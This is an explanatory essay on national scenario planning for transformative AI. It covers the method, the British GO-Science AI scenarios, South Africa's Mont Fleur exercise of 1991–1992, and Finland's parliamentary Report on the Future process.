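# National scenario planning for transformative AI

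## What national scenario planning is and what it is for

National scenario planning is a way for a government to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. A small central team of officials or outside convenors designs the exercise and writes several contrasting accounts of what the world might look like at a chosen date. Experts criticise the drafts, and in some countries members of the public discuss them too. Departments then check their plans against every account, including the ones they think unlikely. British officials have used the method on net zero emissions and wireless networks, and since 2023 on artificial intelligence.

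The case for using scenario planning on AI is largely about timing. *AI's potential futures*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), argues that some developments would be difficult or impossible to change afterwards, so governments need to work out in advance where and when to step in.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, so a highly capable system that nobody used would not qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though exact definitions differ between exercises. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, counts AI R&D as automated once AI agents can speed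 up the whole process at least threefold, whether or not anyone deploys them that way. Such automation would make the pace of change depend on how capable AI becomes, which is what planners are trying to foresee.

The last term, time horizon, measures the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published by Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), draws on figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In the report, the horizon for software tasks at a success rate of about 50 per cent rises from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. The report adds that the tasks are structured and that a long horizon in software does not imply equal autonomy elsewhere.

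### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future. It is written to test plans and has no probability attached. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely an event is, and anyone can later score it against the outcome.

The same worry about AI and jobs can be expressed as a scenario or as a forecast. In one of the 2026 British scenarios, AI becomes able in 2029 to automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform. Competition pushes firms to adopt it fast, and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs by 2030. Most of the profits go abroad, which leaves Britain more dependent on the United States. An invented forecast on the same subject might read: "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 British office employment will be at least a fifth below its 2026 level."

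The forecast is easy to score. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If office employment does fall by a fifth, the forecaster's penalty is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If it does not, the penalty is 0.09. One score proves little, but the average over a hundred forecasts separates good forecasters from bad ones. No comparable test exists for the scenario. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so a drop of a twentieth in office employment would not prove this one wrong. The scenario shows an official how events connect: why the jobs go, where the money ends up, and which other departments have a problem as a result. But with no test to expose it, a poor scenario can stay in use for years.

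*Scenarios* (1985), by Pierre Wack, who directed scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, makes the classic case against relying on forecasts. Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and they fail at major shifts, when a company most needs them. In his example, the median of five prominent forecasts in the summer of 1981 was for American output to grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science's guide for civil servants, gives the underlying reason: forecasting models rest on a fixed view of how the system works, and over longer periods the system changes.

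Wack's complaint applies most strongly to projections that give a single figure. A forecaster who gives upheaval a 30 per cent chance has allowed for it. Scenario writers therefore need an argument beyond the failures of 1982 for leaving out probabilities altogether.

### Deep uncertainty and the missing probabilities

The argument starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, people do not know the outcome but can put defensible odds on it, as a life insurer does. Under uncertainty they cannot. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes sharpened the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for the American research institute RAND. They call uncertainty deep when analysts have no answer to at least one of these questions, or when the people who must decide disagree about it:

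- which model describes how the important factors interact;
- what probabilities to attach to the main unknowns in the model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI plausibly meets all of these conditions. People disagree about the model, including whether AI mainly replaces workers or mainly assists them. There is no record of earlier transformative AI from which to estimate probabilities. Even people who agreed on all the facts could disagree about whether faster growth would be worth the loss of a million careers.

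According to Wack, Shell's managers routinely staked $5 million or $50 million on drilling a well with no idea what they would find, yet they could do nothing with his team's early scenarios. They could base decisions about drilling on geological theory, comparisons with similar rock and familiar ways to spread the risk. They had no such structure for thinking about the future of the oil market, and the scenarios, which only listed possibilities, did not provide one.

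GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario in its 2026 set as out of scope, because it holds that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Leaving likelihoods out also has a practical benefit, since Lempert, Popper and Bankes warn that analysis can end in gridlock when people who share a decision cannot agree on its assumptions. Two departments that disagree over whether rapid AI progress has a 10 or a 40 per cent chance can still agree to ask what they would do if it happened. Readers who are given probabilities may also be tempted to plan for the most likely future and ignore the rest, which defeats the purpose of having a set of scenarios.

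Withholding probabilities makes it harder to judge which programmes are worth funding. A £1 billion programme that helps in only one of five scenarios may be good value if that scenario has a one-in-five chance, and a waste of money if the chance is one in a thousand. If the central team gives no probabilities, officials will rely on their own private estimates, which nobody else can examine. Shell's scenario planners did judge likelihood. In 1972 Wack's team regarded an oil supply disruption as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 it treated a disruption as certain, with only the date and size in doubt.

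The RAND study raises a more radical objection, that any small number of stories about the future is bound to be wrong. It argues that analysts should instead have computers generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for policies that do reasonably well across most of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents this approach as robust decision making. It addresses the problem of omitted futures better than a handful of narratives can. But it needs a model that can generate the futures, and for AI that model is one of the things in dispute. It also produces far more scenarios than a minister could read.

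### How a team builds and uses a set

Scenario planning begins with a scoping question and a date. A question about "the future of the car" leads to a different exercise from one about "the future of mobility", and the narrower wording can hide the changes that matter most. In its toolkit, GO-Science recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally 10 to 20. That advice is hard to apply to AI. The 2026 British scenarios describe 2030, only four years after publication, with a short sketch of how each might develop towards 2040.

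Next the team looks for critical uncertainties, the factors that are both highly important to the future in question and highly uncertain. Participants usually list whatever is driving change, from demography to regulation, and place each driver on a chart with importance on one axis and certainty on the other. The team uses the important, uncertain drivers to develop the scenarios, and includes the important drivers with a certain outcome in every one. Wack thought that finding these certain drivers was fundamental to serious planning. He compared them to the flood that follows a monsoon over the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, anyone who knows the river can predict the day the flood will reach each town downstream. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 British scenarios is that AI becomes substantially more capable by 2030, even in those where progress slows.

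The team then describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for each critical uncertainty and combines them. The standard beginner's method is a two-by-two matrix, in which two uncertainties give four combinations. It is easy to explain, but two uncertainties rarely capture a subject as wide as AI. Morphological analysis handles more by listing every combination of outcomes and removing those that contradict themselves. Each added uncertainty with two outcomes doubles the list, so the five in Britain's first set of AI scenarios give 32 combinations, and the nine yes-or-no questions that CFG used give 512.

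There are too many futures to consider all 512 carefully, so CFG tests small groups of outcomes and discards every combination that contains a group it has ruled out. Nine questions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible answers, so there are 144 pairs of answers to check. For example, CFG ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments in a world without automated AI R&D, which removed 128 of the 512 combinations.

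An AI race without automated R&D is logically possible. CFG excluded it because it believed governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings, and a sceptic could reject that belief. CFG also left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it considered these futures unlikely. The grid makes such choices visible, but the team still has to decide what to exclude.

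Planners turn each surviving combination into a narrative and give it a name that does not reveal which future they prefer. Scenarios for government use are normally "policy-off", meaning they leave out any new action by that government. If a scenario already contained a successful retraining scheme, nobody could use it to find out whether the country needed one.

The next step is stress-testing, which checks whether a given policy would still work in each scenario. GO-Science suggests assigning one group to each scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has come true and judges whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification, without changing the scenario to make a policy work. For example, a hypothetical scheme to retrain call-centre staff as junior programmers would look weak even in the slowest of the 2026 British scenarios, where AI writes nearly all code by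 2030. Income support for displaced workers would be of some use in all five scenarios, but its cost would vary widely. The workshop takes about two hours, and GO-Science calls a single one "rough and ready".

Some teams add backcasting, in which they choose a preferred future and work back to the steps that would lead to it. This brings the government's own choices back into the analysis.

Finally, the team should choose signposts in advance. These are observable events or measurements that show which scenario the world is moving towards. For example, the team might decide today that a time horizon of one working week by a certain date would count against its slow scenarios. Choosing early matters because almost any news can later seem to confirm a favourite scenario. GO-Science expects scenario work to help people recognise early warning signs, but none of the twelve tools in its toolkit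 is devoted to choosing signposts.

### Origins at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn developed the scenario as a planning tool at RAND in the 1950s, when he wrote out how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's approach and wondered whether a company could use it. Shell began trials in 1971 and adopted scenario planning throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis that its planners had warned about. According to a history in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

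Wack reported less success at Shell than the popular story suggests. His first French exercise combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the country's rules for the oil market, to make four scenarios. Civil servants still learn this kind of two-by-two matrix, but Wack found that it yielded only obvious and conflicting advice. The far richer scenarios of 1972 impressed top management, yet no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. He concluded that his team should have aimed to change how managers saw the world, because a good document was of little use otherwise. A national exercise has the same problem with government departments, and it also has to contend with elections every few years.

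### The central team and the public

A central team keeps the scenarios coherent. It has to hold the date and definitions constant, reject contradictory combinations and stop each department from adding its own favourite worry. In Britain much of this work falls to GO-Science. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* explains that GO-Science often works with departments to turn early signs of change into scenario narratives. The central team also provides access to ministers. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, signed the foreword to the 2026 AI scenarios, and departments will find scenarios with her name on them harder to ignore than a consultant's. Access matters most before the text is finished because, as GO-Science observes in the toolkit, futures work has its effect when decision makers take part in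 the process rather than simply receive a report.

Such a team lacks distance from government. Its members tend to talk to the same experts and share the same sense of what is normal.

One remedy is public dialogue, a structured discussion in which members of the public get information and time before giving their views, unlike in an opinion poll. Organisers recruit a group that broadly reflects the population and let it question specialists and policymakers at some length. The dialogue can show what people value, which is the part of deep uncertainty that expertise cannot settle. Economists, for example, cannot tell a country how much disruption to accept in return for growth. Dialogue can also give officials knowledge they lack. One British public body took its scenarios for the internet to farmers, pensioners in a care home, patients at a pain clinic and schoolchildren, and asked what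 living in each future would mean for them. In the net zero project, GO-Science used a dialogue to learn how plausible people found each of four scenarios and what trade-offs they saw.

Legitimacy is harder to define. The idea is that people accept a difficult decision more readily if citizens like themselves had a real part in preparing it. That means helping to make the scenarios, not just commenting on them once they are final. GO-Science warns that dialogue takes considerable time and money, that a badly recruited group will be biased, and that organisers should know beforehand how participants' views will influence the result.

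### From two parts to a shared baseline

A shared baseline is a single set of assumptions about the future that all departments of a government are asked to plan against. McLean's foreword states this as the ambition for the 2026 British scenarios. The reasoning that would lead from a central team and a public dialogue to such a baseline is seldom written out, but it seems to need these claims:

1. Left to themselves, departments plan on conflicting assumptions about AI.
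2. One credible set of scenarios, used by all of them, removes the conflict.
3. Public involvement lets the set survive political change.

Government departments could plausibly be planning on conflicting assumptions about AI. A finance ministry might expect AI to raise productivity while an employment ministry, budgeting for the same year, assumes that few people will lose their jobs to it. Whether such conflicts are common or harmful is an empirical question. Some disagreement may even be useful, because if every department holds the same mistaken view, no one in government will notice the mistake.

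The claim that one shared set of scenarios removes the conflict between departments' plans is more doubtful. With five scenarios to choose from, departments can all cite the same publication and still plan for different futures, and a budget eventually needs a single figure. The claim holds only if officials test each plan against the whole set and somebody with authority checks that they did. Even at Shell, where top management backed scenario planning, two thirds of the decision centres carried on much as before.

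The argument relies most on public involvement, but how that would protect scenarios from a change of government is its least obvious part. An incoming minister can easily drop a predecessor's strategy, but might find it harder to drop scenarios that thousands of citizens had discussed and opposition parties had accepted. This requires the public to know that the scenarios exist, which a dialogue with a hundred participants does not achieve. A permanent institution with a legal duty to produce scenarios might protect them better than any amount of public discussion. Scenarios can also become outdated without an election. GO-Science published its first AI scenarios in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026 because AI technology, investment and geopolitics had changed.

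## South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios, 1991–1992

The best-known attempt to write scenarios for a whole country began outside government, in the middle of a conflict. A white minority had ruled South Africa since 1948 under apartheid, a system of racial segregation. In February 1990 the president, F. W. de Klerk, announced that he would free Nelson Mandela, legalise the African National Congress (ANC) and other opposition parties, and open talks on a political transition. Between then and the first elections open to all races, in April 1994, politicians, unions and companies met in dozens of forums to argue about housing, schools and the constitution. One of these forums used scenarios and was named after its meeting place, the Mont Fleur conference centre in the wine country outside Cape Town.

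### The convenors and the team

Large companies had already tried the method on South Africa. The mining group Anglo American hired Wack as a consultant after he retired from Shell, and from 1986 its executive Clem Sunter toured the country presenting two possible futures, a "High Road" of negotiation and a "Low Road" of confrontation. The financial groups Nedcor and Old Mutual sponsored another exercise, also with Wack's help. Pieter le Roux, a development economist at the University of the Western Cape, and Vincent Maphai, its head of political studies, wanted the opposition to respond with scenarios of its own. Le Roux asked Adam Kahane, who led a scenario team at Shell in London at the time, to run the meetings. Kahane's *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2012) gives the project's original name as "An Alternative Scenario Planning Exercise of the Left".

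The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German social democratic foundation, offered Le Roux money to hold a conference on the country's future. According to Thought Leader, a South African commentary site, he ran a scenario exercise instead because he doubted the value of events at which delegates repeated their stated positions. The foundation became the main funder, and the Swiss Development Agency also contributed.

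Kahane advised Le Roux to recruit some "awkward sods" who would challenge the others. Le Roux consulted members of the ANC and the more radical Pan-Africanist Congress (PAC), and chose current and potential leaders rather than staff from his own institute. The team's 1992 text, presented in Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2019) with a later introduction by Kahane, puts the membership at 22 but lists 25 participants, including Kahane and the project's administrator. Four of those listed held ANC posts, including Trevor Manuel, its head of economic planning, and his colleague Tito Mboweni. Mosebyane Malatsi was a PAC economist, and Johann Liebenberg was a senior manager at the Chamber of Mines, which represented the industry most entangled with apartheid.

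The team was less balanced than its reputation suggests. The team's own text describes the exercise as the work of a left-of-centre group, and six members, including le Roux and Maphai, worked at the University of the Western Cape. The list of members identifies nobody as a politician from de Klerk's National Party, although one businessman sat on the president's economic advisory council. Nobody represented the Inkatha Freedom Party, a largely Zulu party that opposed much of what the ANC wanted. Kahane later wrote that this omission diminished the project.

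### Three workshops and a rule about "could"

The team held three-day meetings in September and November 1991 and March 1992. Members first agreed that the country faced a political crisis of legitimacy and violence, an economic crisis of stagnation and unemployment, and a social crisis in communities whose schools and health services could not cope. They concluded that each crisis made the others worse, so a remedy for only one would fail.

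Members then proposed 30 stories about the next ten years, including revolution, a right-wing revolt and a free-market utopia. They cut the list to nine by checking the stories for plausibility and internal consistency, and had narrowed it to four by the end of the second workshop. They did research and consulted outsiders between meetings, and refined the drafts at the third workshop.

The main rule was that participants could talk about what might happen, but not about what they predicted or wanted. They also took part as individuals, so their stories did not commit their parties to anything. This let Manuel suggest a future modelled on Chile, which he called "Growth through Repression" to mock the ANC's own slogan, "Growth through Redistribution". The rule also exposed wishful thinking. Malatsi told a story in which the Chinese army helped the liberation movements defeat the government.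 As Kahane remembers it, Malatsi realised while telling it that this could not happen, sat down, and never raised it again.

Some members had been enemies. Howard Gabriels, who worked for the German foundation, had been an official of the mineworkers' union during a 1987 strike in which 15 workers died, and Liebenberg had negotiated against him. At Mont Fleur, Liebenberg stood at a flip chart and calmly wrote down Malatsi's description of an "illegitimate, racist regime". These stories come from people who enjoyed the workshops, but they make it plausible that the rule let adversaries listen to each other in a way that formal negotiation did not.

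### Four futures from three questions

The team arranged the four surviving stories as branches from the negotiations then under way:

1. Do the negotiations produce a settlement? If not, the result is Ostrich.
2. Is the transition rapid and decisive? If not, the result is Lame Duck.
3. Are the new government's policies sustainable? If not, the result is Icarus, and if they are, it is Flight of the Flamingos.

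In Ostrich, foreign governments grow more tolerant of white South Africa, and de Klerk's government hardens its position. Talks collapse, and the government forms a "moderate alliance" that the liberation movements reject. Mass resistance, repression and capital flight follow, until the parties probably resume talks in a worse position. The team developed this scenario ten days after white voters had endorsed the negotiations in a referendum, when most observers expected an interim government within months. The talks ran into serious trouble soon afterwards. The team had taken seriously a possibility that most people had dismissed, but it had not estimated how likely Ostrich was, so this does not show that it could forecast.

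Lame Duck begins with a settlement full of minority vetoes and "sunset clauses" that slowly phase out the old order. A compulsory coalition governs for most of the decade and can agree only on the weakest policies. The team thought even an effective coalition would fail, because investors would hold back until they knew who would govern next.

In Icarus, a popular elected government tries to eliminate the backlog of poverty at once, through heavy spending, food subsidies and controls on prices and foreign exchange. Living standards rise for a year or two. Then the budget deficit passes 10 per cent, the currency falls, inflation rises sharply, and the economy collapses. The poor end up worse off than before, and the country probably returns to authoritarian rule. The team took the pattern from Latin America.

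In Flight of the Flamingos, the government spends carefully on social needs and wins the confidence of business. Growth starts slowly but averages almost 5 per cent a year over the period, and the incomes of the poor rise by 6 to 9 per cent a year, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for the rich. Some members hoped that Flamingos would prepare the way for socialism, and others for a freer market.

Three yes-or-no questions would normally give eight combinations, but the branching design leaves only four because each "no" ends the story. That made the set easy to explain in a newspaper, but it excluded a slow transition with sound economic policy. The exclusion depends on the team's belief that investors would not wait, which a supporter of gradual change could have disputed.

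Mont Fleur also broke two conventions that civil servants now follow. The names make clear which future the team preferred, and the scenarios are not policy-off, since each one depends on decisions by its intended readers. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) explains why national scenarios tend to include such decisions. A company writes scenarios about a business environment it can hardly influence and then works out its options. A nation can influence its own future, so its options become part of the scenarios.

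### How the scenarios reached parties and the public

The team held a press launch at Johannesburg's main airport on 27 August 1992, according to the University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992). It published the scenarios as an insert in a national weekly newspaper, the Weekly Mail, and released a 30-minute video that combined cartoons with presentations by members. The filmmaker, Lindy Wilson, suggested the scenarios' bird names. Kahane's accounts differ on the length of the insert and the number of groups briefed. His introduction, published by Global Business Network, gives 14 pages and more than 50 groups, while his 2012 book gives 16 pages and more than 100 organisations.

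Neither account says how many people attended. For comparison, Galer reports 25,000 to 30,000 people at Sunter's talks and more than 45,000 at talks on the Nedcor and Old Mutual scenarios. Mont Fleur may well have had a smaller direct audience, but it had better access to the opposition because its members could take the stories to their own parties.

The PAC, for example, had not yet given up its armed struggle when Malatsi presented the scenarios to its national executive. He told them that Icarus was the calamity that would follow if the ANC came to power, and that if the ANC avoided the mistake, "we will push them into it". A committee member asked why the team had no scenario of successful revolution. Malatsi replied that he had tried to write one but could not make it convincing within ten years, and he offered to take any better version back to the team. Le Roux recalled that nobody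 could supply one. The executive later spent a full day debating strategy, and the PAC went on to lay down its arms, contest the election and revise its economic policy. Malatsi said that Mont Fleur had influenced those revisions "directly or indirectly".

### Icarus and the ANC's economic policy

The ANC's supporters expected it to borrow and spend heavily to undo the inequalities of apartheid. Manuel and Mboweni supported the team when it presented Icarus to the party's national executive, which included Mandela. Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party, argued there that the ANC should take Icarus seriously, citing the failure of socialist programmes in the Soviet Union. In government after 1994, the ANC instead kept strict control of public finances, a change the journalist Allister Sparks named "The Great U-Turn". An article from Kahane's consultancy, Reos Partners, attributes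 this change to Mont Fleur and credits the exercise with helping to avert an economic disaster.

The 1992 text shows that the warning came before the policy and that Manuel and Mboweni helped to write the warning. Manuel was later finance minister for 13 years, and Mboweni governed the central bank for ten. The rest of the evidence for its influence is testimony. In 1999 Mboweni reassured bankers by telling them "We are not Icarus". Manuel said in 2000 that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to current policy, but that "a fair amount" of the policy went back there. Kahane, who left Shell to make a career of work like Mont Fleur, quotes no budget or cabinet paper whose reasoning relies on the scenario. In 2000 the United Nations Development Programme commissioned a history that called the project "a spectacular success", but Galer notes that its researchers relied mainly on interviews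 with participants.

Icarus also lacked the detail a finance minister would need. The team admitted it did not know how large a deficit South Africa could sustain, or at what point social spending would become reckless. Someone who wanted much higher spending than the ANC eventually allowed could have claimed to be heeding the same warning.

There are several other explanations for the policy. Kahane accepts that fiscal caution won partly because it matched the global economic consensus, and partly because Manuel and Mboweni held influential posts for so long. They might have reached the same views without Mont Fleur. Slovo's argument drew on Soviet experience, which he knew well without any scenarios. The outgoing government also brought ANC leaders into contact with Derek Keys, a businessman turned politician (Africa Is a Country, *The future of white South Africa*, 2014). The economic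 historian Sampie Terreblanche, whom Galer quotes, found the same warning against populist spending in the corporate scenarios. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Icarus helped ANC economists argue for restraint, which other pressures also favoured.

The results are also disputed. Kahane credits fiscal discipline with raising annual growth from 1 per cent in 1984–1994 to 3 per cent in the following decade. The country's return to world markets in the same years probably accounts for some of that increase, and 3 per cent was still well below the rate in the Flamingos scenario.

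### Bond's objection

Patrick Bond, a left-wing political economist, attacked the fashion for scenario planning in a 1993 review, "Scenario plundering". In the passages Galer reproduces, Bond complained that the exercises reflected a desire among sponsors and "carefully handpicked participants" to reach a deal rather than produce good analysis, and that they avoided the problems hardest to solve. Africa Is a Country makes a similar complaint about the setting, where ANC policymakers absorbed orthodox economics over a glass of wine.

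At least one contemporary, David Schmidt of the democracy institute Idasa, also saw a deal in Mont Fleur. In his satirical sketch of December 1992, a panellist summarises Mont Fleur's advice as being that the National Party must hand over power quickly and the ANC must then exercise "strict macro-economic discipline".

Galer replies that Bond overlooks how scenario work helps its participants. He argues that, whatever the quality of the analysis, it can give people with widely divergent views a common language and sometimes lead them to consider futures they had not thought of. He concedes that the scenario programmes seem to have been part of a wider campaign to bring free-market economics to the new South Africa.

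This reply answers only part of the objection, because a common language can make it easier for leaders to strike a deal at other people's expense. Critics whom Galer cites argue that the poorest 40 per cent of households became worse off under the policies that followed. The team's own text also supports Bond's point about hard problems, since it leaves open how much social spending was too much. But the left-wing members were not simply giving in to business. Rob Davies, a researcher on the team and later a minister, defended Flamingos because he thought its gains for working people could shift the balance of forces towards the deeper changes socialists wanted.

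### A vocabulary that rivals shared

Mont Fleur's best-supported achievement is that its terms caught on among people who agreed on little else. De Klerk defended himself by saying "I am not an Ostrich". Global Business Network records that a preacher urged a congregation to be Flamingos and that someone on a rural radio phone-in worried about Lame Duck. Long afterwards, a commentator on the South African news site Daily Maverick used Icarus as a name for costly plans for nuclear power and national health insurance.

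By March 1992, five months before the launch, the team had settled what these names meant. An ANC or PAC official who disliked the message of Icarus could not easily dismiss it as mining-company propaganda, because the party's own economists had helped write it. Members of the public could use the names and argue with them, but by then they could not change the stories.

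## Finland and Singapore: permanent foresight offices and national conversations

When Mont Fleur ended, its members went back to their parties and employers, and nobody had the job of writing the next set of scenarios. Finland and Singapore, both small, trade-dependent countries, made that job part of government, and their officials write new national scenarios every few years. Finland publishes its scenarios and parliament has to respond to them, while Singapore keeps most of its scenarios inside government and consults the public separately.

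### How Finnish ministries write their report

Since 1993 the Finnish government has sent parliament a Report on the Future in every electoral term. The report now has two parts. Civil servants write the scenarios in Part 1, and the government chooses a theme for Part 2. *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (Valtioneuvosto, 2025), the newest Part 1, describes four scenarios for 2045.

In 2022 Parliament required officials to write Part 1 from evidence, with wide participation and without political steering. In an earlier resolution, it had told the government to study futures in which international cooperation goes badly, and added that this would not conflict with Finland's official goals. Officials may well need such permission, because a ministry can look disloyal when it describes its own policy failing.

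The Prime Minister's Office coordinated the drafting, and all eleven other ministries took part. In November 2024 they published an almost 500-page analysis of 26 drivers of change. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Preparation of Report on the Future continues*, the government planned to submit Part 1 in spring 2025, but Part 1 came out that September.

The drafters rated how uncertain each driver was and how much it could affect Finland, and checked which drivers most affected each other. This gave them 14 critical uncertainties, including the European Union, Russia, migration, the green transition and technological disruption. In a workshop on each uncertainty, experts used a two-by-two matrix to describe four possible outcomes. For Russia, one axis was whether its imperial ambitions succeed, and the other was whether power rests on institutions or on one person.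 The four outcomes include a Russia much like Vladimir Putin's, where the ambitions succeed under personal rule, and a democratising Russia, where they fail and power rests on institutions.

Fourteen uncertainties with four outcomes each allow about 268 million combinations. The team used morphological analysis to find groups of outcomes that could plausibly occur together, and turned four of the groups into scenarios. Each outcome appears in exactly one scenario, which keeps the scenarios distinct but also links outcomes that could occur separately. For example, the only scenario in which technology companies dominate has a weak and fragmenting Russia, so the set doesn't include a future for a defence planner who wants to consider an aggressive Russia in such a world.

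### Four versions of 2045

These are the outcomes the four scenarios assign to some of the main uncertainties:

| Scenario | Technology | United States | Russia | Democracy and the rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World of Cooperation | Techno-optimism | The American dream | Democratising | High-trust democracy |
| World of Tech Giants | Techno-dynasties | Declining influence | Weak centre, diverging regions | Under the power of large companies |
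| World of Blocs | Techno-struggle | A power player | Much like Putin's | "Vetocracy" |
| Crumbling World | Techno-recession | The American nightmare | Fascist | Controlling authoritarianism |

In the World of Cooperation, countries have strengthened international rules and adapted their economies to ecological limits. Responsible use of technology has raised productivity. But Finland might feel so safe that it neglects to prepare for crises.

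*Tulevaisuustutka* (2026), a set of slides from Uudenmaan liitto, the regional council for the Helsinki area, summarises the other three scenarios. In the World of Tech Giants, technology companies have great economic and political power, and the balance between states and other actors is unstable. In the World of Blocs, rivals compete for resources, technology and influence. In the Crumbling World, ecological collapse threatens to bring down society and the economy at the same time. As at Mont Fleur, the names make the writers' preferred future obvious.

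The drafters also supplied "wild cards", surprising events that users can drop into a scenario to disturb it. Examples include the break-up of Russia, an ice age in Europe and the end of the World Wide Web.

Each ministry then listed the opportunities, risks and preparations that each scenario implied for its own field. The drafters used this work to draw up a list of actions that Finland should take whichever scenario comes closest to the truth. Several parliamentary committees concentrated on this list, and it is probably the easiest part of the report for a minister to use. The cabinet added its own chapter, which stressed room for manoeuvre in the public finances, strong defence and internal security, and better education. These priorities make sense in all four scenarios, but they are so general that most Finnish governments could have chosen them without scenario planning.

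### What Finland assumes about AI

The scenarios cover AI under technological disruption, one of the 14 uncertainties, rather than as an uncertainty of its own. The four outcomes for technological disruption differ mainly in who controls technology and whether it flourishes or stalls. The analysis behind the scenarios describes technological progress as fast and non-linear, and AI as a general-purpose technology that is changing daily life, business and society more and more radically. According to the analysis, generative AI is expected to change work significantly, and AI systems may increasingly serve to weaken democratic processes.

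Parliament's Committee for the Future (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta) heard criticism of this treatment from experts, according to *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), the committee's formal reply to the government. They said the drafters should have built radical technological change more firmly into the overall picture. In their view, the report does not examine how developments that are neither linear nor manageable would affect the scenarios or policy choices.

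The timetable makes this worse, because ministries published their analysis of the drivers in November 2024 and parliament did not complete its response until May 2026. The committee observed that AI capabilities now change from month to month, so an 18-month gap matters a good deal for AI, though it matters little for slower trends such as population ageing.

The committee made up for some of this with its own hearings on AI in spring 2026. One submission described a 2035 in which AI depends on a long international chain of data, cloud services, chips and software. If a few suppliers dominate, a faulty update from one could disrupt hundreds of processes in many sectors at once. The submission also considered self-improving systems, in which coding agents write, test and develop working software, partly without direct human control. Permanent software products would then matter less and access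 to computing power more. Systems that provide services and systems that attack them would each improve rapidly in response to the other.

This is the closest the Finnish material on AI comes to discussing AI R&D automation, but a system that keeps rewriting the software behind a public service does not necessarily help to build a more capable AI model. The submission also treated continued AI progress as settled. Its main uncertainty was whether the transition would be orderly or would leave some people and organisations permanently behind.

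An expert cited a 16 per cent fall in early-career employment in American occupations exposed to AI. Researchers had found no similar effect in Finland or Denmark, possibly because Finnish companies were slower to adopt AI. The expert worried that automating routine tasks could take away the simpler work through which young people learn a trade.

The committee has assessed new technologies since 2013, which gives some idea of how well Finland anticipates technological change. In 2013 its reviewers ranked open data and big data as potentially the most influential of 100 technologies. By 2018 neural networks and deep learning ranked first, four years before ChatGPT made such systems familiar to the public. The 2026 edition, *Societal transformations 2026–2045*, published by the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta), used AI in its research and is intended for readers to explore through an AI system.

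### Forty dialogues and an unclear purpose

Between 2023 and 2025, the government and the Erätauko Foundation, a Finnish organisation that promotes constructive discussion, held 40 dialogues about the country's future. About 300 people took part and talked about their hopes and worries. The organisers made a particular effort to include young people. In the foundation's method, a facilitator asks a small group to speak from personal experience and listen to one another, and the group does not have to reach agreement.

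The government devoted a chapter of its report to the results of the dialogues, but their effect on the scenarios is much harder to find. The report's overview of the drafting process lists six stages, from the analysis of drivers to the final list of actions, none of which mentions the dialogues. Experts who appeared before the committee valued the dialogues but could not tell how they had influenced the scenarios, the priorities or the conclusions. They also asked what kind of knowledge a dialogue produces and how officials should weigh it against expert analysis.

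The three hundred people who discussed their hopes in the dialogues may know better than officials what a future would be like to live in, though they cannot tell the Prime Minister's Office whether China will become less predictable by 2045. The experts found this perspective missing from the scenarios. According to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, the drafters described the future mainly through states and large structures. Some experts complained that readers could not see which groups would gain or lose in each scenario. The dialogues could have helped with that if the organisers had shown people the draft scenarios and asked where they would fit in. The government seems instead to have used the dialogues to collect views alongside the scenario work.

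In 2022, Parliament had asked for a better process, with open discussion with civil society both during the drafting and after publication. In 2026 it made a narrower demand, that the government use dialogues to assess the questions identified in the report from the viewpoint of everyday life. That would at least give the dialogues a defined purpose, but participants could end up joining after officials have chosen the questions.

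### Parliament answers

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo presented the report to parliament on 21 October 2025. The record of that debate, Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025), shows that the speaker's council proposed sending the report to the Committee for the Future and giving other committees until 1 March 2026 to comment. Seven of the 16 committees invited to comment did so, but the finance committee did not.

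The Committee for the Future heard more than 50 experts in two rounds of hearings. In autumn 2025 it asked about the quality of the report and the process behind it. In spring 2026 it chose its own subjects, including AI, the Arctic and how people outside Europe see the changing world order. Members from eight parties took part in the committee's final decision on 22 April. On 27 May the full parliament adopted the committee's proposed resolution, published as Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026).

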